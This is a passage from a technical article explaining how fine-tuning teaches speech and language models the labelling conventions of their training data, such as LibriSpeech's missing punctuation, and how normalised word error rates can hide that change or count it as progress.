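# How fine-tuning transfers labelling conventions to a model, and how a model's own outputs can preserve its original behaviour

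## What labels, conventions and fine-tuning are

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network that already works and training it further on a smaller collection of examples, so that it does a particular job better. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the output the trainer wants. For a speech recogniser, the input is a recording and the label is a transcript; for a chatbot, they are a question and an answer. The network before fine-tuning is called the base model.

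Labels reflect choices that the task doesn't require, such as whether a transcript has commas, whether "ten" is written as "10", or whether an answer is one word or a paragraph. When such a choice is made systematically, it is called a labelling convention. Fine-tuning teaches a model these conventions along with the task. For example, Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, writes ordinary sentences with capitals and full stops. After fine-tuning on a standard research corpus, it can stop using either, even though nobody set out to remove them. One possible remedy is to train the model partly or wholly on text that the base model wrote.

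### Whisper's training transcripts

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it. Earlier speech research usually standardised transcripts before training, but they left theirs mostly unchanged and trained Whisper to predict the raw text. Whisper therefore produces punctuation without a separate component for it.

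Whisper processes a recording in 30-second pieces. Its encoder turns the sound into an internal representation, and its decoder writes the transcript one token (a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The decoder predicts each token from the audio and the text so far. Whisper learned to predict the commas in its training transcripts like any other token, and it writes normal sentences because people who caption videos mostly do.

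Radford and colleagues also selected for punctuated text when they filtered the training set. Many transcripts on the internet are the output of older speech recognisers, and they did not want their model to learn what they call "transcript-ese", so they wrote rules to detect and remove such text. They treated a transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case as almost certainly machine-made, and a complete absence of commas as another sign.

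The same raw transcripts also taught early Whisper models to produce speaker names, because captions often include them. The names were plausible but nearly always wrong, since half a minute of audio rarely reveals who is talking. Radford and colleagues removed this behaviour by fine-tuning briefly on the transcripts without speaker names. This is a small example of how a model can learn a convention from its labels and lose it after a short training run on labels that follow a different one.

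### LibriSpeech's transcripts

LibriSpeech is the corpus on which speech researchers most often train and compare English recognisers. According to its page on OpenSLR, a site that distributes speech data, it contains about 1,000 hours of read English, which Vassil Panayotov prepared with help from Daniel Povey. The recordings come from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. Kocabiyikoglu, Besacier and Kraif, in *Augmenting Librispeech with French Translations*, count 5,831 chapters from 1,568 books and print some of the transcripts. One, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, reads "WHAT IS A CAUCUS RACE", without the hyphen and question mark in Lewis Carroll's text.

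Panayotov's README for the corpus, hosted in copy on Hugging Face, explains the difference. The reference transcripts come from the books' texts at Project Gutenberg, a free library of digitised books. Software matched those texts to the recordings and cut both into short utterances, in most of the corpus at any silence longer than 0.3 seconds. The punctuation was lost somewhere in this processing. Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the corpus for speech synthesis in *LibriTTS*, list its all-upper-case text and lack of punctuation among its drawbacks. They wanted to restore both capitalisation and punctuation because capitals and commas carry information about emphasis and pauses.

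The missing marks can be recovered, which is good evidence that they were in the source. In *LibriSpeech-PC*, Meister, Novikov and colleagues (2023) traced the transcripts back to the books, aligned the two and copied over the case and punctuation. They kept over 90% of the hours in every part of the corpus. They dropped much of the rest for trivial reasons, such as an accent in "Kutúzov" that the transcript lacked.

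Calling LibriSpeech "human-labelled" is therefore imprecise. People wrote the text, often more than a century ago, and other people read it aloud, but nobody transcribed the recordings by ear. A script removed part of the published text, including question marks, so their absence doesn't reflect a listener's judgement.

Stripping the punctuation was reasonable at the time, because older recognisers produced lower-case words without punctuation, and a second model then restored it. As Meister and colleagues explain, these recognisers needed unpunctuated references, so most public speech datasets come with the punctuation already removed. These datasets are now used on Whisper, whose filters treated text in all capitals without commas, like LibriSpeech's transcripts, as machine-generated.

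### What fine-tuning does to a model

During fine-tuning, the trainer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the labels more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. With a minus sign in front it becomes the cross-entropy loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

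Here $\Phi$ stands for the parameters, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, and $y_t$ is the label's token at position $t$. To compute the loss, we take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct label token, given the input and the earlier part of the label, then add up these logarithms over all the labels and flip the sign. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss.

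Suppose the base model has reached the end of a sentence and gives probability 0.9 to a full stop and 0.02 to ending the transcript without one. If the label has the full stop, this position adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$ to the loss. If the label ends without it, the position adds $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$, and the next adjustment will make that ending more likely.

Fine-tuning methods differ in which of the model's parameters they can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. It produces a second model as large as the first, and the trainer still has the old behaviour only if someone kept a copy of the old parameters.

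Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is Hu and colleagues' cheaper alternative. A network stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the trainer picks. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, a large language model in which one $12{,}288 \times 12{,}288$ matrix holds about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 correction to that matrix holds 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model, and subtracting $BA$ after training restores the base model.

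A small correction can still learn thoroughly from the training data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA, training 0.8 million parameters, and got an average score of 89.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Earlier researchers had trained all 355 million parameters and got 88.9. There is no obvious reason a correction that learns the task this well would miss the style of the labels.

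Soft prompts leave all the model's weights unchanged. An ordinary prompt is text, which the model converts into a list of vectors, one for each token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of that list and trained only those, with the same cross-entropy loss. The vectors need not correspond to real words. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480 trainable numbers. Prefix tuning, a closely related method, inserts trainable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. The user can return to the base model by leaving the vectors out.

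Lester and colleagues also found a convention that was hard to change with a soft prompt. Their model, T5, had learned in its original training to begin every output with a special marker, because every training target began with one. They expected full fine-tuning to remove this behaviour easily and a soft prompt to have difficulty, since a prompt cannot change the part of the network that produces the text. The results mostly matched their expectations. With soft prompts, several mid-sized versions of the original T5 never learned to output a valid answer on many tasks, and scored zero on them. Further training of the whole model on ordinary text largely fixed this. The largest version performed well even without that training, so soft prompts do not always have this difficulty.

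### Measuring what came out

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate, or WER. It compares the output with a reference transcript and counts the edits that would turn one into the other:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number deleted, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number of words in the reference. The LibriSpeech transcript "THE NIGHT WAS DARK AND A COLD WIND BLEW" has nine words. A recogniser that wrote "THE NIGHT WAS DARK AND COLD WINDS BLEW" would have deleted one word and substituted another, for a WER of 2/9, or 22%. Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. One of the smaller Whisper models scored 225.8% on a set of Mongolian recordings.

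The formula doesn't measure meaning. If a recogniser got every word of the same sentence right but wrote it in ordinary lower case, a literal comparison would count all nine words as wrong. Missing punctuation can also count as an error. In an example from Meister and colleagues, a model writes "I was done" where the reference ends with a full stop. They treat the full stop as a fourth token, so the score is 25%.

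Researchers therefore usually apply text normalisation before scoring, which strips both texts of case, punctuation and variations in spelling. Whisper's English normaliser runs through twelve steps. Among other things it deletes anything in brackets, drops "um" and "hmm", expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and rewrites "Ten thousand dollars" as "$10000". (In speech synthesis the same term means something else, namely spelling out figures and abbreviations as a person would say them. Zen and colleagues use it in that sense, and their software moves numbers in the opposite direction from Whisper's.)

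Inverse text normalisation converts bare words back into text with capitals, punctuation and numerals. Older systems did this in a separate step after recognition. Whisper learned to produce finished text directly from sound, and Radford and colleagues count removing the extra step as an advantage. The drawback is that when an adapted Whisper stops punctuating, no later step corrects the output.

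WER looks only at the text that a model finally produces. To see how far the model's predictions have moved, researchers often use the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose only two continuations are possible at some position, a full stop or the end of the transcript. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the adapted model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence from base to adapted is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the models' predictions were identical. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the order matters, and different training methods use different orders.

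A written label is a distribution that puts probability 1 on a single token. With this distribution as $P$, the KL divergence reduces to $-\log Q(\text{label token})$, the cross-entropy that the label adds to the training loss. Putting probability on an equally good alternative does not reduce this loss.

### Conventions, errors and lost abilities

To interpret a change in a model's output after fine-tuning, we need to distinguish conventions from label errors. A convention is a choice among correct outputs. "$68 million" and "sixty-eight million dollars" are both faithful transcripts of the same speech, and a corpus that always uses one of them has a convention. A label error is a label that is wrong about its input. If a LibriVox reader skips a word and the transcript, taken from the book, still includes it, the transcript is wrong. Zen and colleagues name readers' slips among the causes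 of such mismatches, and they discarded every sentence that failed an automatic word-for-word check against the audio. This removed 78,058 of the 262,107 sentences in one large portion of the corpus, though some of these must have failed because the software misheard a correct reading. Someone who listens carefully enough can correct a label error, but listening more carefully won't restore commas that a transcript omits by convention.

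A recogniser that has stopped writing commas may have lost the ability to tell where they belong, or it may still have that ability but give commas a low probability because the labels had none. People call both forgetting, and the transcripts look the same either way. Researchers can test which has happened by trying to restore the behaviour, with a prompt that calls for punctuation or a small amount of further training. If punctuation returns at once and in the right places, the model probably never lost the ability. Whisper's guesses at speakers' names disappeared after only brief fine-tuning, which suggests a change in output probabilities rather than a loss of ability, but Radford and colleagues report no attempt to restore them.

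## How a convention in the labels enters an adapted model

The fine-tuning loss treats every token of a label alike, so the model learns a labelling convention, such as leaving out capitals, in the same way that it learns a corrected word.

### One token worked through

Suppose a recording begins with the word "dear" and every transcript in the fine-tuning set is in lower case. Suppose also that the base model gives probability 0.95 to the token "Dear", 0.02 to "dear" and 0.03 to all other tokens. The label has "dear", so the loss at this position is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms). If the label had "Dear", the loss would be $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats. The base model recognised the word correctly, but the difference in capitalisation makes its loss more than seventy times higher. A model that misrecognised the word and gave the correct token a probability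 of 0.02 would have the same loss.

To find out what training does next, we need the gradient, which tells us how the loss changes when each of the model's scores changes. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the label's token is $c$, the loss is $-\ln P_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

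$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = P_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the label's token and 0 for every other token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) pictures the resulting update as an arrow that starts at the model's prediction and points to the label. For our example the gradients are as follows.

| Token | Base probability | Gradient if the label has "dear" | Gradient if the label has "Dear" |
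|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 0.95 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| "dear" | 0.02 | −0.98 | +0.02 |
| All others | 0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. The lower-case label therefore pushes the score for "Dear" down and the score for "dear" up, about twenty times as hard as a capitalised label would push them the other way. If we applied these gradients directly to the scores in steps of size one, the probability of "dear" would rise from 0.02 to 0.12, then 0.40, then 0.66. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps, but it pushes the scores in the same direction. The push weakens as the probability of "dear" rises, and after the third step the gradient on its score is only −0.34.

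The change also affects other words. A token's score comes from multiplying a list of numbers that represents the context by a list that belongs to the token. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the gradient for both lists. The gradient for the token's list is $(P_i - y_i)$ times the context's list, so "dear" gains most in contexts that the model represents similarly, such as the starts of other sentences. The context's list also moves away from the list for "Dear" and towards the list for "dear". If the lists for capitalised tokens have something in common, as seems likely, this update also lowers the scores of "Good" and "Yes" at the start of a sentence. A model could then write words in lower case even if those words never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

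### Consistent and scattered differences

Labels can differ from a base model's output systematically or randomly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls annotation errors systematic when they depart from the intended meaning consistently and predictably, and random when they vary unpredictably from item to item. A convention is likewise consistent and predictable, which makes it easy to learn.

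Across many positions that the model can't distinguish, let $q_i$ be the share of labels that have token $i$. The average gradient on that token's score is $P_i - q_i$, which is zero when the model's probability equals the token's share of the labels. If all the labels have "dear", training raises its probability until it is close to 1. If 60% have it, the probability settles near 0.6, and a recogniser that always writes the most probable token will write "dear" every time. If a careless typist instead gets one word in five wrong, in a different way each time, each wrong word has only a tiny share of the labels, and the right word remains by far the most probable at 0.8.

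In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11% of the labels were correct, while each wrong digit accounted for just under 10%. A small network still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. With ten random labels for every correct one, a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

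Their explanation is that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch (the group of examples whose gradients the trainer averages before each update), while the gradients from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. In an infinite batch, random labels shrink the useful gradient without changing its direction. Real training uses small batches, so the cancellation is only partial.

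Wrong labels can do more damage when they are consistent than when they are random. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a model that reads a message and picks an answer from a list, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They deliberately corrupted some of the labels in their 2,818 training examples, which a language model had written. They replaced a label either with a random wrong option or always with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one.

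| Corrupted labels | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20%, consistent | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

At the same error rate, consistent errors harmed performance more than twice as much as random ones. Khan and Misri attribute this to the corrupted examples being consistent with each other, but their experiment can't confirm it because the consistent errors also used the most confusable option. Khan and Misri didn't test a fixed replacement chosen at random. Each corrupted result comes from a single run.

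Rolnick and colleagues had found much less difference. When they concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. The setups could explain this, because they added wrong labels to a fixed supply of correct ones, whereas Khan and Misri replaced correct labels in a small dataset. On borderline messages, where even a model trained on clean labels scores the right answer only slightly above a wrong one, giving a fifth of the labels the same wrong value may be enough to change the model's answer. In both experiments, the correct label was still more common than any wrong one. A corpus that follows a convention throughout contains no examples that depart from it. LibriSpeech's transcripts, for example, contain no commas, so a model can't learn from them where commas go.

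### Why a convention comes early

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* after comparing networks trained on real and random data. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes two similar phases when some training labels are wrong. At first, the correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient, and the network often predicts the true answer even for the mislabelled examples. Later, it memorises the wrong labels and loses some of that accuracy. By this account, a short fine-tuning run is long enough for a model to learn a convention but may be too short for it to learn isolated typing errors.

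Human labelling mistakes are partly random and partly systematic. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that networks memorised people's mislabellings of small photographs more readily than random mislabellings at the same rate. The suggested reason is that people make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures, so their mistakes follow a pattern.

In a large speech experiment, models learned to use the correct script sooner than they learned to spell. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, fine-tuned 24 multilingual recognisers on 50 languages that have little recorded speech, using at most 1,000 clips of each. Before training, the models often wrote a language in the wrong alphabet. For languages outside the Latin script, they used the reference's script on 0% to 78% of the clips, depending on the model. After one pass through the training data, 13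 of the models used it on every clip. Spelling continued to improve after the first pass. Whisper large-v3's character error rate (like WER, but counted in characters) was 17.1% after one pass and 13.4% after ten. The correct script is usually part of the task and not an optional convention, but like a convention it is the same in every label for a language.

Language models also seem to change most in style. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on example answers mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and that about 1,000 examples can be enough to change the form of a model's answers. This would be expected when a capable base model already gives the facts in the label a high probability, because most of the remaining loss then comes from how the answer is worded.

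### Cases beyond punctuation

Lower-case output can appear after very little training. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Whisper large v3 Finetune result is all lowercased*, a user describes fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on five or six hours of speech. The results were "really good" but had no capitals or punctuation, while the original model still produced both. The user suspected that the training transcripts, which were lower-case and normalised, were the cause. This is an anecdote with no published transcripts or comparison run, but we would expect the result from the calculation above.

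Researchers have seen similar effects in soft prompts that learned LibriSpeech's style, a recogniser that learned the spelling conventions of a Russian dataset, and models that learned to answer questions about images in a word or two.

The way a dataset divides its recordings can also act as a convention. Whisper can mark when each stretch of speech starts and ends, which makes it useful for subtitles. *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications* (Timmel, Paonessa and colleagues, 2024) adapts Whisper large-v2 to Swiss German, a group of spoken dialects that people usually transcribe into standard German. The three available corpora total about 500 hours and consist of single sentences. Training on such short clips means filling the rest of Whisper's 30-second window with silence.

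To separate the effect of this format from that of the words, Timmel and colleagues also joined the same sentences into longer recordings with timestamps. They varied the pauses, sometimes overlapped the speakers, and often kept the same speaker for consecutive sentences. They then tested the models on single sentences, 20 hours of television programmes, and a 13-minute phone call between a doctor and a patient. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a transcript shares with a reference (higher is better). SubER is a subtitle error rate that also reflects how the text is divided and timed (lower is better).

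| Test | Original Whisper | Tuned on single sentences | Tuned on joined sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, BLEU | 64.15 | 77.38 | 76.55 |
| Television, BLEU | 63.61 | 47.57 | 51.62 |
| Television, SubER | 30.63 | 51.34 | 41.64 |
| Phone call, BLEU | 48.89 | 35.01 | 47.22 |
| Phone call, SubER | 39.12 | 55.44 | 41.15 |

The model tuned on single sentences improved by 13 BLEU points on single sentences but got 16 points worse on television. It also stopped predicting timestamps. The SubER scores don't fully reflect the loss of timestamps, because Timmel and colleagues ran every model with WhisperX, a program that gets its timestamps from a separate speech detector. They also removed capitals and punctuation before scoring, so neither can explain any of the differences.

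Joining the sentences lowered the score on the sentence test by less than one point and recovered most of the loss on the phone call, so the format caused much of that loss. On television, it recovered only a quarter of the lost BLEU points. The joined sentences were still read aloud or taken from parliamentary records, and television speech may differ from them in many other ways.

Timmel and colleagues got their best results by adding 406 hours of television that the original Whisper had transcribed, along with 125 hours of ordinary German. This model slightly outperformed the original on television, with a BLEU of 64.67 and a SubER of 29.76, and scored 78.08 on single sentences. The television data added both relevant speech and text in Whisper's own style, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

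Whisper had conventions of its own before fine-tuning. When Timmel and colleagues played it the title music of a Swiss weather programme, it reliably wrote "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("subtitles by SWISS TXT"). SWISS TXT is a subtitling company whose credit appears in subtitle files but is never spoken. Whisper had evidently learned from those files to associate the music with the credit.

### Annotators' habits

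Researchers had studied the same problem in written language before Whisper existed. Many datasets for language understanding are crowdsourced, and a few workers often write most of the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on three datasets to test whether models learn these workers' habits. The datasets were OpenBookQA (5,457 science questions by 84 workers), CommonsenseQA (11,096 everyday questions by 132 workers) and MNLI (about 400,000 sentence pairs by 380 workers). The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

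Researchers added a code to each example to identify its writer, which could help a model only if writers' habits were related to the answers. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance. They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised the most productive CommonsenseQA writers well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) between 0.76 and 0.91, but its scores on MNLI stayed below 0.5.

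Finally, they tested models on examples by writers who had contributed nothing to the training set. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five occasional writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. These test sets were small, with roughly 40 to 130 questions each. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

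Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy was lower on new writers' questions simply because those questions were harder. They held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone would not explain. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which is much larger and depends less on a few people.

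This is good evidence that the models used individual workers' habits, but those habits were not only in the labels, as they would be with a transcriber who leaves out commas. The workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so a model could use a link between a worker's phrasing and the answer that worker tended to make correct.

### ImageNet's choice among correct answers

ImageNet, the standard test for image recognition, is closer to the punctuation case, because many of its pictures have several correct labels. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each of 1,000 categories, asked people whether each picture showed the category, and gave each picture a single label. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard could have any of four labels, but only one counts as right.

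In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They collected candidate labels from six image models and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five people judged the candidates for each of the other 24,889 images and could accept several. About 29% of the relabelled images had more than one valid label. Some of these show several objects, and others fall under near-duplicate categories such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

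Beyer and colleagues used the new labels to calculate how often a model would match the original ImageNet label if it always gave a valid label but had no information about which valid label ImageNet used. For images labelled "desktop computer", the calculated rate was 29.9%, while Noisy Student, one of the best models then available, matched the original label 71.1% of the time. For images labelled "cucumber", which often also show courgettes, the figures were 74.2% and 93.2%. The best models exceeded the calculated rate in most of the 253 ambiguous categories examined. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting the labelling procedure.

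Some of the behaviour called "exploiting" is fairly reasonable. A picture that someone found by searching for "desktop computer" probably shows the computer prominently, so a model that names the most prominent object will often match the label. Distinguishing "sunglass" from "sunglasses" can't be justified this way, because the difference exists only in ImageNet's list of categories.

Some of the photographs are also plainly mislabelled, and these errors had the delayed effect described earlier. Beyer and colleagues trained a standard network that scored 82.5% on the new labels after 90 passes through the data, but 81.6% after 900. When they removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels conflicted with another model's predictions, the longer training raised the score from 82.8% to 83.3%.

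*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 12% of the original ImageNet validation labels are wrong and that a third of the images have several valid labels. When scored against the corrected labels, models trained on ImageNet gain at most 1.2 points of accuracy, while general-purpose models that accept both text and images gain 5 to 6. The ImageNet-trained models probably gain less because they had learned the conventions of the original labels, so they lost credit for some answers as well as gaining it for others.

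*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests cause and effect more directly. It studies systems that choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Their accuracy had stayed between 79% and 83% for a decade. The experimenters had a language model relabel the training corpus, then retrained three standard systems on it with nothing else changed. All three improved by several points on test sets that the relabelling hadn't touched, so the original labels had caused at least part of the limit on accuracy.

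### How far a convention spreads

A model can reproduce a convention on every training example without learning when it applies. If all the fine-tuning recordings sound like audiobooks and all their transcripts are in lower case, the rules "write in lower case" and "write in lower case when the recording sounds like an audiobook" give the same training loss. Which rule the model learns depends on its existing representations and on how training happens to change them, so researchers have to test it on other kinds of recording.

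In Zolkepli's experiment, a useful labelling convention carried over to speech unlike the training recordings. When the user tells Whisper large-v3 that a recording is in Malay, it often translates the English parts into Malay. Of the 91 mostly English clips in a public benchmark, it transcribed 57 in Malay. Zolkepli then fine-tuned it on 60 hours of calls to a Malaysian call centre, whose transcribers had kept the English words (about a quarter of the total) in English. The adapted model transcribed none of the 91 clips in Malay, although the benchmark also includes parliamentary speech, street interviews and singing.

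The models that Zolkepli trained on 50 languages changed in the opposite direction. Zolkepli tested them on synthetic recordings that mix English words into Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik, which all use other scripts. The median model wrote 12% of the English words in English before fine-tuning and 1% afterwards. It dropped the rest or spelled them in the other language's script. The training labels for these languages were nearly all in one script, and the models apparently learned to use it for English words too. Their overall error rates on mixed speech still fell in 17 of 20 cases, because they had improved so much at the other language.

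Longer training can make a model more accurate on recordings from its training source but less accurate on other speech. When Zolkepli trained the smallest Whisper model on the call-centre recordings, its error rate on held-out calls from the same source fell from 39.7% after two passes to 30.9% after ten, while its error rate on the public benchmark rose from 28.4% to 36.6%. The error rate of another model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, rose from 7.3% to 11.5% even on the benchmark's own phone calls. Zolkepli comments that a model tuned on one call centre writes what that centre's transcribers write. That may partly explain the results, but the microphones, accents and subjects of conversation also differed.

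These effects all concern how a recogniser writes down speech, but fine-tuning a language model can change its behaviour more widely. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds also behaved as if they were living in the past in conversations unrelated to birds. They called this weird generalization. Here, too, more than one rule fits the training data. A model could learn to use old names for birds, or to answer like someone from the period when those names were current. The second rule is broader, but a model trained on many old books may already represent it well.

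An old bird name carries more information about its source than a missing comma does, so transcripts without punctuation may not have equally broad effects. But a model that associates unpunctuated text with older speech recognisers could still imitate other features of their output, such as their mistakes. A test on punctuation alone would miss this. A researcher could detect it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same recordings, one with punctuated transcripts and one without, and comparing the words they get wrong on unrelated speech.

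## Why word error rates hide the change or mistake it for progress

Researchers usually judge a fine-tuned recogniser by its word error rate on held-out recordings from the same corpus. If the model has picked up a labelling convention, this score can hide the change or make it look like progress. Text normalisation strips case and punctuation before scoring, so a model that has stopped writing capitals and punctuation can score as well as before. Other conventions, such as spellings and filler words, often survive normalisation, so a model that has only learned these conventions looks more accurate.

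### One sentence, several scores

Suppose a speaker says "All right, the plumber can come on Tuesday." and the base model transcribes it exactly that way. The corpus label is "alright the plumber can come on tuesday", and the fine-tuned model writes that instead. Both models recognised the same words, but their WERs depend on the reference and the scoring. In the raw scores below, each punctuation mark counts as a word, and a word with the wrong capitalisation counts as an error.

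| Reference | Scoring | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus label | Normalised | 2/7 = 29% | 0% |
| Corpus label | Raw | 5/7 = 71% | 0% |
| Punctuated, with "All right" | Normalised | 0% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Punctuated, with "All right" | Raw | 0% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Either spelling accepted | Normalised | 0% | 0% |

A researcher would normally report the top row, which makes fine-tuning look like a clear success. Skipping normalisation makes the comparison more misleading, because the corpus label has no punctuation and the base model's punctuation therefore counts as errors. Accepting both spellings scores the words correctly but still hides the fine-tuned model's missing capitals, comma and full stop.

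### How much of the score is formatting

Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2022), in *ESB*, measured how much case and punctuation contribute to error rates. Their benchmark averages orthographic WER, their name for the raw scoring described above, over eight English datasets. Most of the datasets have at least some punctuation in their transcripts. They fine-tuned five systems, then recomputed the averages with more and more formatting removed. The table shows three of them: Whisper, a Conformer (another type of recogniser) from Nvidia, and wav2vec 2.0 with a small language model.

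| Average WER | Whisper | Conformer | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 10.6% | 11.0% | 17.1% |
| Without punctuation | 8.6% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Without punctuation or case | 8.0% | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| Fully normalised | 7.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% |

Normalisation removes about a third of the errors, and more on some datasets. For SPGISpeech, a set of company earnings calls with professionally formatted transcripts, removing case and punctuation cuts Whisper's WER from 5.5% to 2.4%. A model could therefore get much worse at formatting with no effect on its normalised score.

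Whisper has a lower word error rate than the Conformer on raw text but a higher one after full normalisation. The gaps are too small to show that either model is better, but someone choosing between them would pick a different one depending on the scoring.

### Normalisers that suit one model

Whisper's normaliser might favour Whisper. Radford and colleagues developed it by repeatedly looking for harmless differences that had counted as errors in their own models' transcripts, and they warned that this could overfit it to Whisper's style. To check, they rescored Whisper and other open models with a normaliser that the FairSpeech project had developed independently. The two normalisers had similar effects on most datasets, but on WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard, Whisper's own normaliser lowered its WER significantly more than FairSpeech's did.

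The differences came from contractions such as "you're" and from numbers and sums of money. Not penalising these seems reasonable, so OpenAI's normaliser may well be fairer for those datasets. But the check shows that a model's apparent lead can depend on which harmless differences the normaliser's developers happened to notice.

For languages other than English, Whisper's normaliser does little more than remove punctuation and capitals, and it leaves numbers as they are. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) got Whisper large-v3 to spell out numbers without training it, by giving it a prompt in which every number was spelled out. They then scored the model with and without the prompt on recordings from the European Parliament, using references with spelled-out numbers.

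| WER | Whisper | Whisper with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English, numbers left as written | 8.46% | 8.38% |
| English, numbers normalised | 7.87% | 8.36% |
| Polish, numbers left as written | 7.85% | 7.52% |
| Polish, numbers normalised | 6.97% | 7.23% |

The prompt made the transcripts slightly worse but, without number normalisation, slightly improved their score. Fine-tuning on transcripts with spelled-out numbers could also improve the score while making the transcripts worse.

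Number normalisation also introduces errors. Kacprzak and Fraś show that Whisper's English normaliser turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which gives a perfect transcript a WER of 66%.

### The Sova-RuDevices experiment

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, tested whether fine-tuning can seem to improve a model that has only learned a corpus's conventions. They fine-tuned the models whisper-medium and whisper-large-v3-turbo on the training set of Sova-RuDevices, a corpus of Russian voice messages with human transcripts, and saved copies (checkpoints) along the way.

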